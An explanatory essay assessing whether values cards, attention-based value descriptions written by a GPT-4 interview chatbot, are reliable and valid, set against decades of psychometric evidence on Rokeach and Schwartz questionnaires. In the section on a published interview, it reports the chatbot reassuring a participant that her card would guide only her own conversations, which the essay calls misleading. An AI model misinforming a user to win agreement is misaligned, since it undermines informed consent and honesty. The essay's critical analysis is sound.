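# Reliability and Validity of Values Described as Attention in Particular Choices

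## What an attention-based value description claims, and what would test it

Psychologists usually measure a person's values with a questionnaire. Shalom Schwartz's inventories, among the most widely used, score everyone on the same general values, such as security and tradition. Since about 2021, a few researchers have instead been describing a value as a pattern of attention, meaning the things a person looks for, and cares about for their own sake, when making a particular kind of choice. A language model can interview someone and write down such a pattern in about fifteen minutes.

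Whether the result deserves trust depends on what psychologists call its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or a different person makes it. Validity is how well the measurement captures what its makers say it captures. Researchers have tested value questionnaires for both over decades, but they have done very little such testing of attention-based descriptions.

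### Values as patterns of attention

Later work relies on the definition that Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted to collect values from the public to shape how an AI system behaves, and single words like "justice" were too vague for that. So they begin with attentional policies, the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. An attentional policy is constitutive if the person treats attending to that criterion as part of living well, and not only as a means to something else. They define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that often go together in one kind of choice. They write each value on a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of the policies.

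In their example of the difference, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend might check which restaurants are open and which ones allow the intimacy she wants from the friendship. Both checks are attentional policies, since they steer the choice. Only the concern with intimacy belongs on a values card, because opening hours have no connection with anything she wants to honour or cherish.

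Two philosophers supplied much of the theory. Charles Taylor argued in 1977 that people use their values as a language for evaluating options, describing one as noble and another as mundane. Philosophers call this strong evaluation. Ruth Chang contributed the idea that two conflicting values can give way to a more comprehensive one that shows how to balance them.

The emphasis on attention came from research on how people search among options. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021), an earlier draft essay, gives the example of Edelman making a witty remark to colleagues. An observer learns little from seeing him pick that remark over his next-best one. He made the larger choice earlier, when he began directing his attention to finding witty things to say instead of to being kind or precise.

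A definition like this separates values that a single word groups together. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that someone might sum up as "honesty". A person with the card Epistemic Humility attends to doubts that arise from the limits of her methods, and to the line between fact and speculation. A person with Honest Exchange attends to phrasings the listener could misread and to openings for the other person to share what they know. A person with Embodied Authenticity attends to sensations of openness or constriction in her body, which show whether she fully endorses what she is saying. These three people could give "honesty" the same top score on a questionnaire and then attend to different things in the same conversation. In a talk on the work, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore a card's title and description, which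 the software generates, and to look at the policies. Checking whether two cards match therefore requires comparing their policies.

Telling a constitutive policy from an instrumental one is harder than the restaurant example suggests, because people have reasons for nearly everything they attend to. Edelman compares watching the road while driving, speaking carefully because the boss fires imprecise speakers, and being more honest with friends, all of which bring benefits. He proposes asking the person why the policy is wise. People tend to justify an instrumental policy with a few reasons that point to one outcome, such as staying alive. When the policy is constitutive, their reasons are scattered and they feel they have only begun to discover them. He would also ask whether the person would gladly leave the task to a clone, and whether she keeps part of her attention on the outcome while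 doing it. Most drivers would let a clone watch the road, but few people would send one to confide in a friend. Edelman reports that these signs almost always coincide, but he gives no counts, and he concedes that such information is "much harder to verify" than a record of what people chose.

### The interview

Few people talk about their values this way unprompted, so Klingefjord and colleagues built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 and tried it on 500 Americans. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant then wrote what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

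Participants often answer first with a rule or slogan, so the chatbot asks further questions to find the value behind it. It usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. If the answer is a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report on the same trial, gives the example of "Talk to the local religious leader", which may reflect a wish for the girl to have wise mentors. If a participant is stuck, the chatbot can ask for a story about a time she lived by the value. If that doesn't work, it asks about someone she admires and what that person would pay attention to.

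Once the chatbot has a set of policies, it is instructed to check that they matter to the participant as more than means to an end. A separate prompt then turns the policies into a card, and the software searches a pool of earlier cards for a match. If a language model judges that an earlier card expresses the same value, the participant sees that card instead of the new one and says how well it fits. Otherwise the new card joins the pool. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied.

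Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full. It starts from the answer to the abortion question that their rating prompt scored as most ideological, so the case is hard and probably not typical. The participant wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the chatbot pressed for a personal story, she recalled thinking she was pregnant at college, being scared, and not considering the full outcome of her actions. She wrote that she now thinks of how others would feel and turns to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed in nearly the same words.

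The card that followed, Religious Adherence, lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she had not mentioned, and omits other people's feelings, which she had mentioned. She replied "Yes exactly", but then objected that she would not want ChatGPT to encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith. The chatbot twice explained that the card concerned only her own values. In the end she accepted the card for fellow Christians only, and the transcript contains no revised card with that condition. The nearest thing to a check on whether her policies were more than a means to an end is a question about whether they "open up new possibilities" for her.

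### Four claims in one card

Someone who hands a person a card and says "this is one of your values" makes four claims. Suppose the card is Honest Exchange and the person is a manager who gives feedback to staff. The attention claim is that, while speaking, she notices which phrasings a listener might misread. The own-sake claim is that she would still notice them even if misunderstandings had no bad consequences for her. The regularity claim is that she does this in most conversations of this kind, not just the one she described to the interviewer. The wording claim is that the phrases on the card describe what she attends to precisely enough that a stranger who read them would know what to watch for.

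These claims can fail separately. If the manager checks her phrasing every day because the legal department reads her emails, the attention and regularity claims hold but the own-sake claim fails. The main problem with the Religious Adherence card is its wording. Questions about role models threaten the regularity claim, because a participant who describes what an admired grandmother notices may get a card for something the participant only aspires to. The opening question is also a problem because it is about what ChatGPT should consider. A card can therefore be a good description of how a machine should give advice without describing anything the participant does. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from the best values for a human.

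They argue that people cannot easily fake a card, because only someone who regularly lives by a value becomes familiar with the path of attention that goes with it, and a rousing speech or social pressure will not supply the details. This seems partly right for someone speaking unaided, and Edelman's own check depends on it. He suggests that someone with a policy of vulnerability should be able to name recent opportunities for it, some taken and some not, and should know when it is out of place, as when giving directions to a stranger. But in the chatbot interview, the language model writes the details and the participant only has to recognise them. GPT-4 could write a fluent list of things to attend to for a value that nobody in the conversation holds.

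### Which evidence bears on which claim

Test developers already have a procedure for sets of claims like this one. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the usual American reference, is published jointly by the national associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). Its chapter *Validity* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. It advises splitting the interpretation into propositions and supporting each one, and warns that strong evidence for one does not reduce the need for evidence on the others. By that rule, a participant's delight with her card does not show that she attends to what is on it.

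The associations also insist that validity belongs to an interpretation for a particular use, not to the test itself. Values cards have at least two uses. A company that wants instructions for a chatbot may need little more than cards that people endorse on reflection, but a researcher who uses a card to describe a person needs all four claims to be true.

Inter-rater agreement, one form of reliability, is how often independent coders, human or machine, give the same material the same description. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014) treats variation between qualified raters as a source of error. For values cards, measuring agreement requires a rule for when two cards are the same. Klingefjord and colleagues' rule is to merge two cards only if someone told to follow one would have to pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other. This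 could be tested in an experiment with people, but in the trial a language model made the judgement from the text.

Test-retest stability is how closely a person's result on a second occasion matches the first. It is hard to interpret here because Klingefjord and colleagues expect values to change as people learn, so a different card after a year might reflect growth. Growth is a less likely explanation for a different card after a week, unless the interview itself changed the person, which psychologists call reactivity. Internal consistency, which is how closely scores on a scale's items vary together across people, has no obvious counterpart because each card has its own items.

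The primer *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (2018) distinguishes convergent validity, where different ways of measuring the same thing give similar results, from predictive validity, where a measurement forecasts later outcomes. For a values card, the relevant outcomes are choices that were not used to make the card. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not track things it is not meant to measure. For a values card, the most likely of these is skill with words, and Edelman accepts that his method requires people to be articulate.

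AERA, APA and NCME also describe evidence from response processes, meaning what people do in their heads while they respond, which researchers can study through questioning, eye movements or response times. This evidence matters more for values cards than for most questionnaires, because a values card consists entirely of a claim about such a process. Endorsement, a person's own statement that a description fits, is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is also easy to overrate because people may accept a description that would fit almost anyone. Researchers can make the test stricter by showing a foil, a false or mismatched description, alongside the true one.

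| Claim | Evidence that bears on it most directly | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Response processes; convergent validity | Other features than those on the card guide her gaze or her choices |
| Own sake | Questions about reasons, clones and split attention; discriminant evidence | She drops the policy once the payoff disappears |
| Regularity | Test-retest stability; predictive validity | A second interview soon afterwards yields a different card, or the card fails to forecast new choices |
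| Wording | Inter-rater agreement; endorsement against foils | Two coders write different cards from one transcript, or she accepts a stranger's card as readily as her own |

The three people who developed values cards do not present the work as finished. In December 2025 they and a larger group published *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). *Full-Stack Alignment* argues for "thick models of value", structured representations that commit to some account of what a value is. Attentional policies come first in its list of examples, but the same table lists "still mostly theoretical" and "few existing implementations" as problems for the whole approach. The main text is more optimistic and says that such models are already in use and that early research demonstrates their viability. The case it describes at most length is the 500-person trial, and the result it cites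 is that most participants thought the process and its output fair. Its open research questions include whether values elicited through attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways its users would endorse, but not whether a second interview would elicit the same values from the same person.

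## What decades of testing have shown about value questionnaires

Long before anyone wrote a values card, psychologists were testing whether value questionnaires give the same result twice. In 1966 Milton Rokeach, a psychologist at Michigan State University, had students rank the values in two lists of twelve by importance. One list held end states worth reaching, such as equality and wisdom, and the other held ways of behaving, such as being courageous or polite. A later version of his survey had eighteen values in each list. *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, Hollen's 1967 master's thesis, which Rokeach supervised, reports the results when 210 of the students ranked the lists again seven weeks later.

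Hollen compared each student's two rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was .65 for both lists, only slightly above the .62 that, by Hollen's calculation, a student would score after moving all twelve values by three places. Most of the movement was in the middle of the list. The end state that a student ranked first typically moved by about half a place and the one ranked last by a third of a place, while the one ranked sixth moved by two and a half.

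Hollen suspected that bare words like "freedom" were too vague. A revised version gave each value a short definition, and 218 other students took it twice. The list of end states was no more stable than before, and the list of ways of behaving was significantly less stable. The revision also replaced some values, but five of the six ways of behaving that appeared on both versions became less stable too. Hollen suggested, only after seeing the result, that a student can read a bare word unfavourably and rank it near the bottom, whereas the definitions made every value attractive and harder to rank.

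Values cards also replace single words with longer descriptions. Hollen's explanation may not apply to them, because nobody has to rank a card against eleven others. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more detailed descriptions are more repeatable.

An older inventory, the Study of Values by Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon, gave much more consistent scores when people retook it. Hollen cites retest correlations of .89 after one month and .88 after two for its 1960 revision. But respondents chose among specific interests and preferences, and the scorer inferred their values from the choices. Hollen repeats the objection that two people may both be interested in civil rights, each because of a different value. The inventory could measure their interests consistently and still misidentify their values.

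A long-running Dutch panel study still uses Rokeach's survey. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) derives usable scores for eight of Schwartz's ten basic values from the survey's items. Most newer research on reliability and validity, though, concerns Schwartz's own inventories.

### Schwartz's inventories

Schwartz developed the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) from Rokeach's work. Respondents rate how important each of 57 abstract values is as a guiding principle in their life, and researchers combine the ratings into scores for ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) presents evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries.

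Schwartz wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) because teenagers and people with less schooling found the abstract ratings hard (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022). Each item describes what matters to a person, such as being creative and doing things in an original way. Respondents say how much that person is like them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Four of the six options are on the "like me" side, because people tend to think it desirable to call values important. Respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, because Schwartz expects that order to keep their attention on the goal in the portrait and off their general self-image.

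The PVQ has several versions, including one with 40 items, a 21-item version that is part of the European Social Survey, and the 57-item PVQ-RR. The PVQ-RR divides the ten values more finely and adds two, making 19 values with three items each. Researchers can also combine the 19 into four broad "higher-order" values: self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature), conservation (security, rules and tradition), self-enhancement (achievement and power) and openness to change.

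*Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values* (2001) reports an early check of whether the portraits measure what the SVS measures. Two hundred Israeli students completed both, and their results showed convergent and discriminant validity. The two inventories share an author and a theory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a very different kind of measure would be.

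### Internal consistency

Test developers usually report internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items on the scale, σ<sub>i</sub>² is the variance of item *i* (how widely people's answers to it spread), and σ<sub>T</sub>² is the variance of people's total scores. If answers to the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If the same people score high on every item, the totals spread much further and alpha approaches 1.

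Suppose five people answer three items about tradition, all concerning family customs. The researcher then replaces the third item with one about religion, and these five people's religious feelings happen to be unrelated to their attachment to family customs.

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 (customs) | Total | Item 3 (religion) | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
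| Ben | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| Cora | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| Dan | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Eve | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

The variances of the three original items (2, 0.8 and 2) add up to 4.8 and the variance of the totals is 10.8, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 4.8/10.8), or .83. The religion item has the same variance as the item it replaces, but the variance of the totals falls to 6.8 and alpha to .44. Alpha falls because religion and family customs are different parts of tradition, not because anyone answered carelessly. It counts that difference as error, and would do so even if all five people gave exactly the same answers a month later.

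This is why short scales for broad values score low. When the items have equal variances, the formula simplifies to

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where *r̄* is the average correlation between items. At an average correlation of .3, a scale has an alpha of .46 with two items, .56 with three, .72 with six and .89 with eighteen. A test developer who covers a broad value with varied questions lowers the correlation, and one who keeps the questionnaire short lowers the number of items. The German researchers behind *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* found alphas between .60 and .74 on the 21-item PVQ and gave these two reasons for not having expected more. The developer could raise alpha by asking almost the same question three times, but the scale would then measure something narrower.

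The fullest record for the PVQ-RR comes from Schwartz and Cieciuch, who combined the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. The scales for the four higher-order values, with 9 to 18 items each, had a mean alpha of .84 and passed .70 in every group. The scales for the 19 narrow values had a mean alpha of .70. Fifteen of them passed .60, the threshold Schwartz and Cieciuch set for three-item scales, in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Of the other four, independence of thought passed in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in 4.

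When researchers use the PVQ-RR to score the original ten values, its alphas are higher on average than those of the older inventories:

| Inventory | Mean alpha for the ten basic values | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR (57 items) | .76 | 49 |
| PVQ-40 | .64 | 57 |
| SVS | .61 | 94 |
| PVQ-21 (European Social Survey) | .57 | 34 |

Some of the lead over the shorter PVQs is just length, since 51 of the PVQ-RR's items go into these ten scores.

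Humility's mean alpha was .47, which by the simplified formula means that its three items correlate at only about .23 with each other. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave a Chinese version to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and also got .47 for humility, along with .54 for face (protecting one's public image) and .55 for being dependable. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility lies between self-restraint and putting other people first, so closely similar items may be unable to cover it and researchers may have to accept an unreliable index. They may be right, and they note that humility scores have still helped predict attitudes and behaviour. But the same evidence is also consistent with the three items not measuring one thing.

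### Stability over weeks and years

Alpha is calculated from answers given in a single sitting, and Schwartz and Cieciuch have no retest data. The evidence on whether scores are stable comes from much smaller studies that follow the same people over time.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave the PVQ to 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. Rank-order stability, which is high when the people who score above others on a value still do so later, averaged .69 across the ten values over the first interval and .77 over the second. They also correlated each person's earlier and later orderings of the ten values. For three quarters of the respondents, this correlation was above .45 over the first interval and above .61 over the second, so a quarter of them had an ordering that agreed only loosely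 with the one from four years before.

Adolescents' values are less stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to follow the 19 narrower values over time. In it, 465 high-school students, three quarters of them boys, completed the questionnaire four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Rank-order stability over the three years ranged from .30 for freedom to choose one's own actions to .56 for obeying rules.

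The adolescent study also shows that correlating a person's value profiles over time can overstate how stable that person's values are. The average correlation between a student's earlier and later profiles was .66. But most people rank the values in roughly the same way, so even two strangers' profiles would usually correlate. In the typical group in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, caring for one's own people comes first and power over others comes last. The adolescent study therefore also reports distinctive stability, which removes what a student's profile shares with the average one. Distinctive stability was .45, so about a third of the apparent stability came from what nearly everyone has in common.

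Correlations over these long intervals reflect both measurement error and real change. In the study of young adults, achievement became less important on average over the eight years and conservation became more important, but the coefficients can't distinguish that kind of change from careless answers. A retest after a few weeks gives a better estimate of measurement error, because values have had little time to change. Hollen's seven-week figure comes from such a retest, but for an early version of a ranking survey. He also cites a study that gave the Allport-Vernon inventory to 446 adults twice, twenty years apart, and found correlations of around .50.

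### The circle of values

Unlike a simple list of values, Schwartz's theory predicts how people's ratings of different values will be related. He arranges the values in a circle, with those that one action can serve together, such as pleasure and excitement, next to each other, and those that conflict, such as excitement and security, on opposite sides. People who rate one value highly should therefore tend to rate its neighbours highly too, and the values across the circle less highly.

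Researchers test the prediction with multidimensional scaling, a procedure that turns a table of correlations into a map on which closely correlated values lie close together. When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled their 49 groups with equal weight, all 19 values came out in the predicted order. They then compared each group's map with the pooled one and counted a similarity index above .90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the dimension that separates personal from social values, and 40 matched on the one that separates growth from self-protection. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not match on the second. For the ten original values, the average index was .95, compared with .53 in an earlier analysis of SVS answers from 53 samples of teachers.

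This is probably the strongest result in the record, since a vague or badly worded questionnaire would probably not produce the right order of 19 values by chance. But the order on the map comes from differences between people, so it doesn't follow that the values conflict within every person. The theory also doesn't fit equally well everywhere. Wang and colleagues found that the Chinese map generally agreed with the theory, but that some of the 19 values were out of their predicted places. Most of the earlier, smaller Chinese samples they review fit the theory fairly poorly.

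A correct order also doesn't guarantee that neighbouring values are distinct. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz discuss early tests of the short version in the European Social Survey, in which the estimated correlations between neighbouring values were close to or greater than 1. True correlations can't exceed 1. Such estimates mean the statistical model cannot separate the two values, and one response was to merge them, leaving seven values instead of the theory's ten.

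The longer PVQ-RR separates most values well, except those within self-enhancement. On the strictest of the three fit measures that Schwartz and Cieciuch used, the model that treats achievement, wealth and dominance as separate values was acceptable in only 22 of the 49 groups. They got it to fit everywhere by adjusting the model in each of the problem groups after seeing the data, which makes a good fit much easier to reach. The fit was worse in less developed countries, and they speculate that people who live with scarcity distinguish less between kinds of self-interest.

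### Equivalence across countries

Suppose the average Greek scores higher on security than the average Swede. Greeks may care more about security, or the items may be easier to agree with in Greek. To tell these apart, researchers test for measurement invariance, which has three levels. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same values in every country. Metric invariance adds that a given increase in the value raises the answer to an item by the same amount everywhere. Scalar invariance adds that two people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. A fair comparison of national averages needs all three.

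In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, self-transcendence, conservation and openness to change met the configural and metric standards across all 49 groups. Self-enhancement met neither at first, but after the researchers adjusted the model for two pairs of similar items, it met the configural standard and nearly met the metric one.

None of the four came close to meeting the scalar standard. For self-transcendence, a fit index on which 1 is perfect fell from .947 to .877 when the model assumed scalar invariance, and Schwartz and Cieciuch allow a fall of at most .01. They had expected this with so many groups and declined to publish national norms. Researchers can therefore use the PVQ-RR to compare how countries rank values, or how strongly a value is associated with an attitude in each country, but not to say that one country values tradition more than another.

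The short version in the European Social Survey has the same problem. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews several studies of it. Even after merging neighbouring values to leave seven, researchers found metric but not scalar invariance. Invariance sometimes holds better across smaller sets of countries. An experimental version of the 57-item questionnaire, tried in eight Westernized countries, reached full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the 19 values in most of those countries.

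### Other people's ratings, and behaviour

Everything so far depends on what respondents say about themselves. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues) compared people's accounts of their own values with other people's judgements of them. The median correlation was .47 for the four higher-order values, close to the .51 for the Big Five personality traits. A correlation of .47 means the two accounts share about a fifth of their variance, which is well above chance and perhaps more than one would guess for something as private as a value. But a friend may know that someone prizes tradition only because that person often says so, in which case the friend is repeating the self-report.

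*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies in which the link between a value and the common, recurrent behaviours that express it varied widely from one value to another. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour. Pleasure, power, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

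The weak group is awkward for the theory, since benevolence is among the values that people rate highest. Social pressure may explain part of the weakness. Most people help a friend move house or stop at a red light whether or not they prize kindness or obedience, so there is little variation in behaviour for the scores to predict. People choose more freely whether to go to religious services or take up skydiving.

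Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, begin from the usual finding that values are weakly to moderately related to behavior. They propose that the relation is stronger among people who consider the value important, so a single correlation for everybody would understate it for them. This is plausible, because someone devoted to tradition has a reason to act consistently towards it that an indifferent person lacks.

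Low reliability also lowers these correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a value and a behaviour truly correlate at .50, and the two scales have reliabilities of .60 and .70, the observed correlation will be about .32. By the same rule, a humility score with a reliability of .47 could not correlate above .69 with anything, however closely humility and behaviour were connected. A modest correlation may therefore reflect a weak connection, an unreliable scale or both.

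Another reason is that people rarely act on one value at a time. In Schwartz's theory, behaviour results from trade-offs among relevant values, and Schwartz and Cieciuch advise researchers to include opposing values when they study what a value is associated with. A woman who values achievement highly may still leave work early every day if she values her family more, so her achievement score alone would be misleading.

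### From a general value to a particular choice

Schwartz and Cieciuch repeat Schwartz's 1994 definition of values as "transsituational goals, varying in importance", and the inventories reflect it. No portrait in the PVQ-RR is about a particular decision, and Bardi and Schwartz studied common, recurrent behaviours. A score is therefore meant to measure someone's general priorities, and the tests described here are evidence of how well it does.

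Some earlier researchers did include situations. Hollen describes a 1942 test by Woodruff in which people judged eight possible courses of action in each of three personal problems. Woodruff used their judgements to learn how important twelve general values were to them, not to describe how they had thought about any one problem. More recently, a few researchers have compared PVQ scores with the values people express in specific situations.

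The portraits also leave out why something matters to a person. Some PVQ-RR items describe people for whom it is important to be wealthy. A father who wants money only so that his children can study may truthfully answer that such a person is very much like him, and this will raise his score for power through resources just as it would for someone who enjoys being rich. In Klingefjord and colleagues' terms, the questionnaire does not separate what people care about for its own sake from what they need as a means.

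Suppose two sisters have to decide whether to ask their 84-year-old father to stop driving. They might give identical answers to all 57 items, with the highest marks for caring for family, safety and personal freedom. One sister watches for late braking and missed signs when she rides with him. The other listens to how he talks about the trips he still makes, and for whether he has begun to give some up himself. The first may well ask for the keys this month and the second may wait until he raises the subject, a difference their scores could not have predicted.

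## What participants say about their own values cards

The two sisters should have different values cards, one about noticing danger early and the other about hearing what their father wants, and each should recognise her own. Researchers have measured recognition with more people than any other property of values cards, in a trial of 500 Americans that Klingefjord and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2024.

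### The trial and its survey

The researchers recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for studies. They describe the sample as representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. In a customer case study, Prolific (2024) describes the sample as balanced by sex, age and ethnicity, though it adds that the team needed people from across the political spectrum. The participants come from a pool of more than 120,000 people. Prolific screens them for attention and comprehension and advertises them as good at writing free-text answers. They are probably more articulate than the average American, which should help in an interview about values.

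Participants recruited online may also like AI more. In OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a summary of the ten projects it funded, including this one, some teams reported that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. That optimism went with more enthusiasm for how AI models behave.

The full trial followed a pilot with 50 people. Each participant first did the interview about one of the three questions to ChatGPT, which usually took about five follow-up questions. They then picked the cards from other people that would be wise to apply to the same question. Next, they read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. The software combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a network in which an arrow from one card to another means that most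 voters thought the second one wiser in a given context. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 distinct cards and 100 arrows.

Nearly all participants (97%) reached a card, including people who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". In a survey at the end, participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. By that count, 89.1% felt the process represented them well. Just over 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that 71% found the process clarified their thinking, and that Republicans endorsed their values more strongly than Democrats did.

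These are high numbers, and the 97% is useful in itself, since nobody could know beforehand that ordinary people would get through such an interview. "We were very unsure if this is going to work", Klingefjord told Prolific. But the survey did not assess participants' own cards separately. The question about representation was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?", which covers both the participant's own card and the cards by other people that the participant had voted for. Someone whose own card was poor could truthfully answer yes if they had voted for a better one.

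Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether ideologically committed people felt misrepresented. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, and found no correlation between the ratings and the answers to this question. They take this as a sign that the interview gets past slogans without making people feel that someone is trying to convert them. That may be right, but almost everyone answered favourably, which leaves little variation for the ratings to correlate with. The result would be the same if people answered favourably whatever their card contained.

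### What 89% of participants agreed to

The trial's other headline figure, 89%, concerns the finished graph, and its meaning changes from one description to the next.

| Where the figure appears | What 89% are supposed to have agreed to |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the trial paper | The final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest |
| Results section | Their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph |
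| Appendix on ideology | The winning "wiser" value deserves endorsement ahead of their own |
| Edelman and colleagues, 2025 | Both the process and the output were fair |

According to the results section, each participant saw their own card next to two neighbours from the graph, one that other people had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise, and said whether their card's position was fair. Participants judged only a small part of the graph, so the abstract's wording about the whole graph goes beyond what they were asked.

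The appendix describes a different question from the one in the results section. A participant can think that her card's position fairly reflects how people voted and still believe that her own value is wiser. The results section also reports on all participants who saw their position, while the appendix covers only those whose value ranked below another. Since the appendix refers back to the results section for its figure, Klingefjord and colleagues most likely asked one question and later paraphrased it in a way that overstated the result.

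They build on the paraphrase to argue that participants retroactively endorsed values that others had judged wiser, and that people could therefore check the moral reasoning of a system more capable than themselves. A participant's judgement that their card has a fair place gives very little support to that argument. Edelman and colleagues' version, in which 89% agreed that both process and output were fair, seems to merge the fairness question with the separate question about representation.

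### The comparison with Pol.is

For comparison, the researchers ran two more studies on Pol.is, a platform where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Each study had 300 people and 25 starting statements. One repeated a 2023 exercise by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, asking people to help pick rules for an AI chatbot and starting from statements used in the original. The other asked only about the abortion question and started from the opening messages of participants in the interview trial. Klingefjord and colleagues report higher scores for the interview than for Pol.is on every relevant survey question.

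If people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, they should do so in all three studies, so that habit cannot explain the difference between them. The comparison is weaker evidence that the cards are accurate, because the studies differ in so many other ways. The interview group answered an attentive chatbot's questions about themselves and received a personal summary, while the Pol.is groups voted on strangers' sentences. In the abortion study, those sentences were raw first answers, which the interview is meant to get beyond. People might well prefer the interview even if every card were slightly wrong.

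A study could isolate the effect of the card by interviewing all participants in the same way, then giving half of them the card GPT-4 wrote for them and the other half a card written for someone else who chose the same question. If the second group felt nearly as well represented, participants' satisfaction would be coming from the interview.

### A conditional yes

A survey turns each participant's view of a card into a number, and the interview software turns that view into a submitted card. Part of the view can be lost in the process, as in the published interview with the Christian participant, whose card was called Religious Adherence.

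The chatbot asked her about the card three times and changed the question each time. She first gave a conditional yes. It then asked whether she would be satisfied with the card as it was, and she said no. Finally, it narrowed the question to her own conversations with ChatGPT, and the interview ended when she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians."

Her condition matters because GPT-4 had turned her conviction into a kind of religious pluralism. She cares about people following one religion, which she believes to be the true one, but the card instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their own religious beliefs, whatever these are. If a Muslim user asked for advice, she would recommend the opposite of what ChatGPT would say if it followed the card.

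The chatbot's reassurance that her card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users was also misleading. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes its goal as a single model that people of every ideology and culture can consider wise, shaped by the winning cards in a shared graph. Her card did not win, because other participants judged a card called "Faith-anchored personal growth" wiser, but she gave her last, partial yes after hearing an account of the project that does not match the institute's.

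Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success in which the process gathered her constitutive attentional policies. They do not say how she answered the survey, but she reached a card, so she presumably counts towards the 97%. That figure does not distinguish her from someone who was delighted. One unusual transcript cannot show that many acceptances were like hers, but counting the conditional acceptances across all the transcripts would show how common they are.

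### The transfer test

Another part of the trial tested whether cards apply beyond the question they came from. If a card from the abortion question applied only to abortion, it would be useless for guiding a model in other conversations. So when participants picked wise cards from other people, the software mixed cards from the question they had chosen with cards from the other two. Participants picked cards from their own question 38.2% of the times they saw one, and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time.

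Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise, since otherwise participants should have picked only cards that came from their own question. But participants would also pick cards from their own question and from other questions equally often if their choices did not depend much on whether a card suited the situation. They passed over more than 60% of the cards they saw, so they were choosing on some basis, but it is unclear whether that basis had anything to do with the context.

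That is hard to answer because of how the software selected the cards. It took the 12 cards with the most votes per showing and the 12 newest, then showed the six most similar to the participant's own card. It measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

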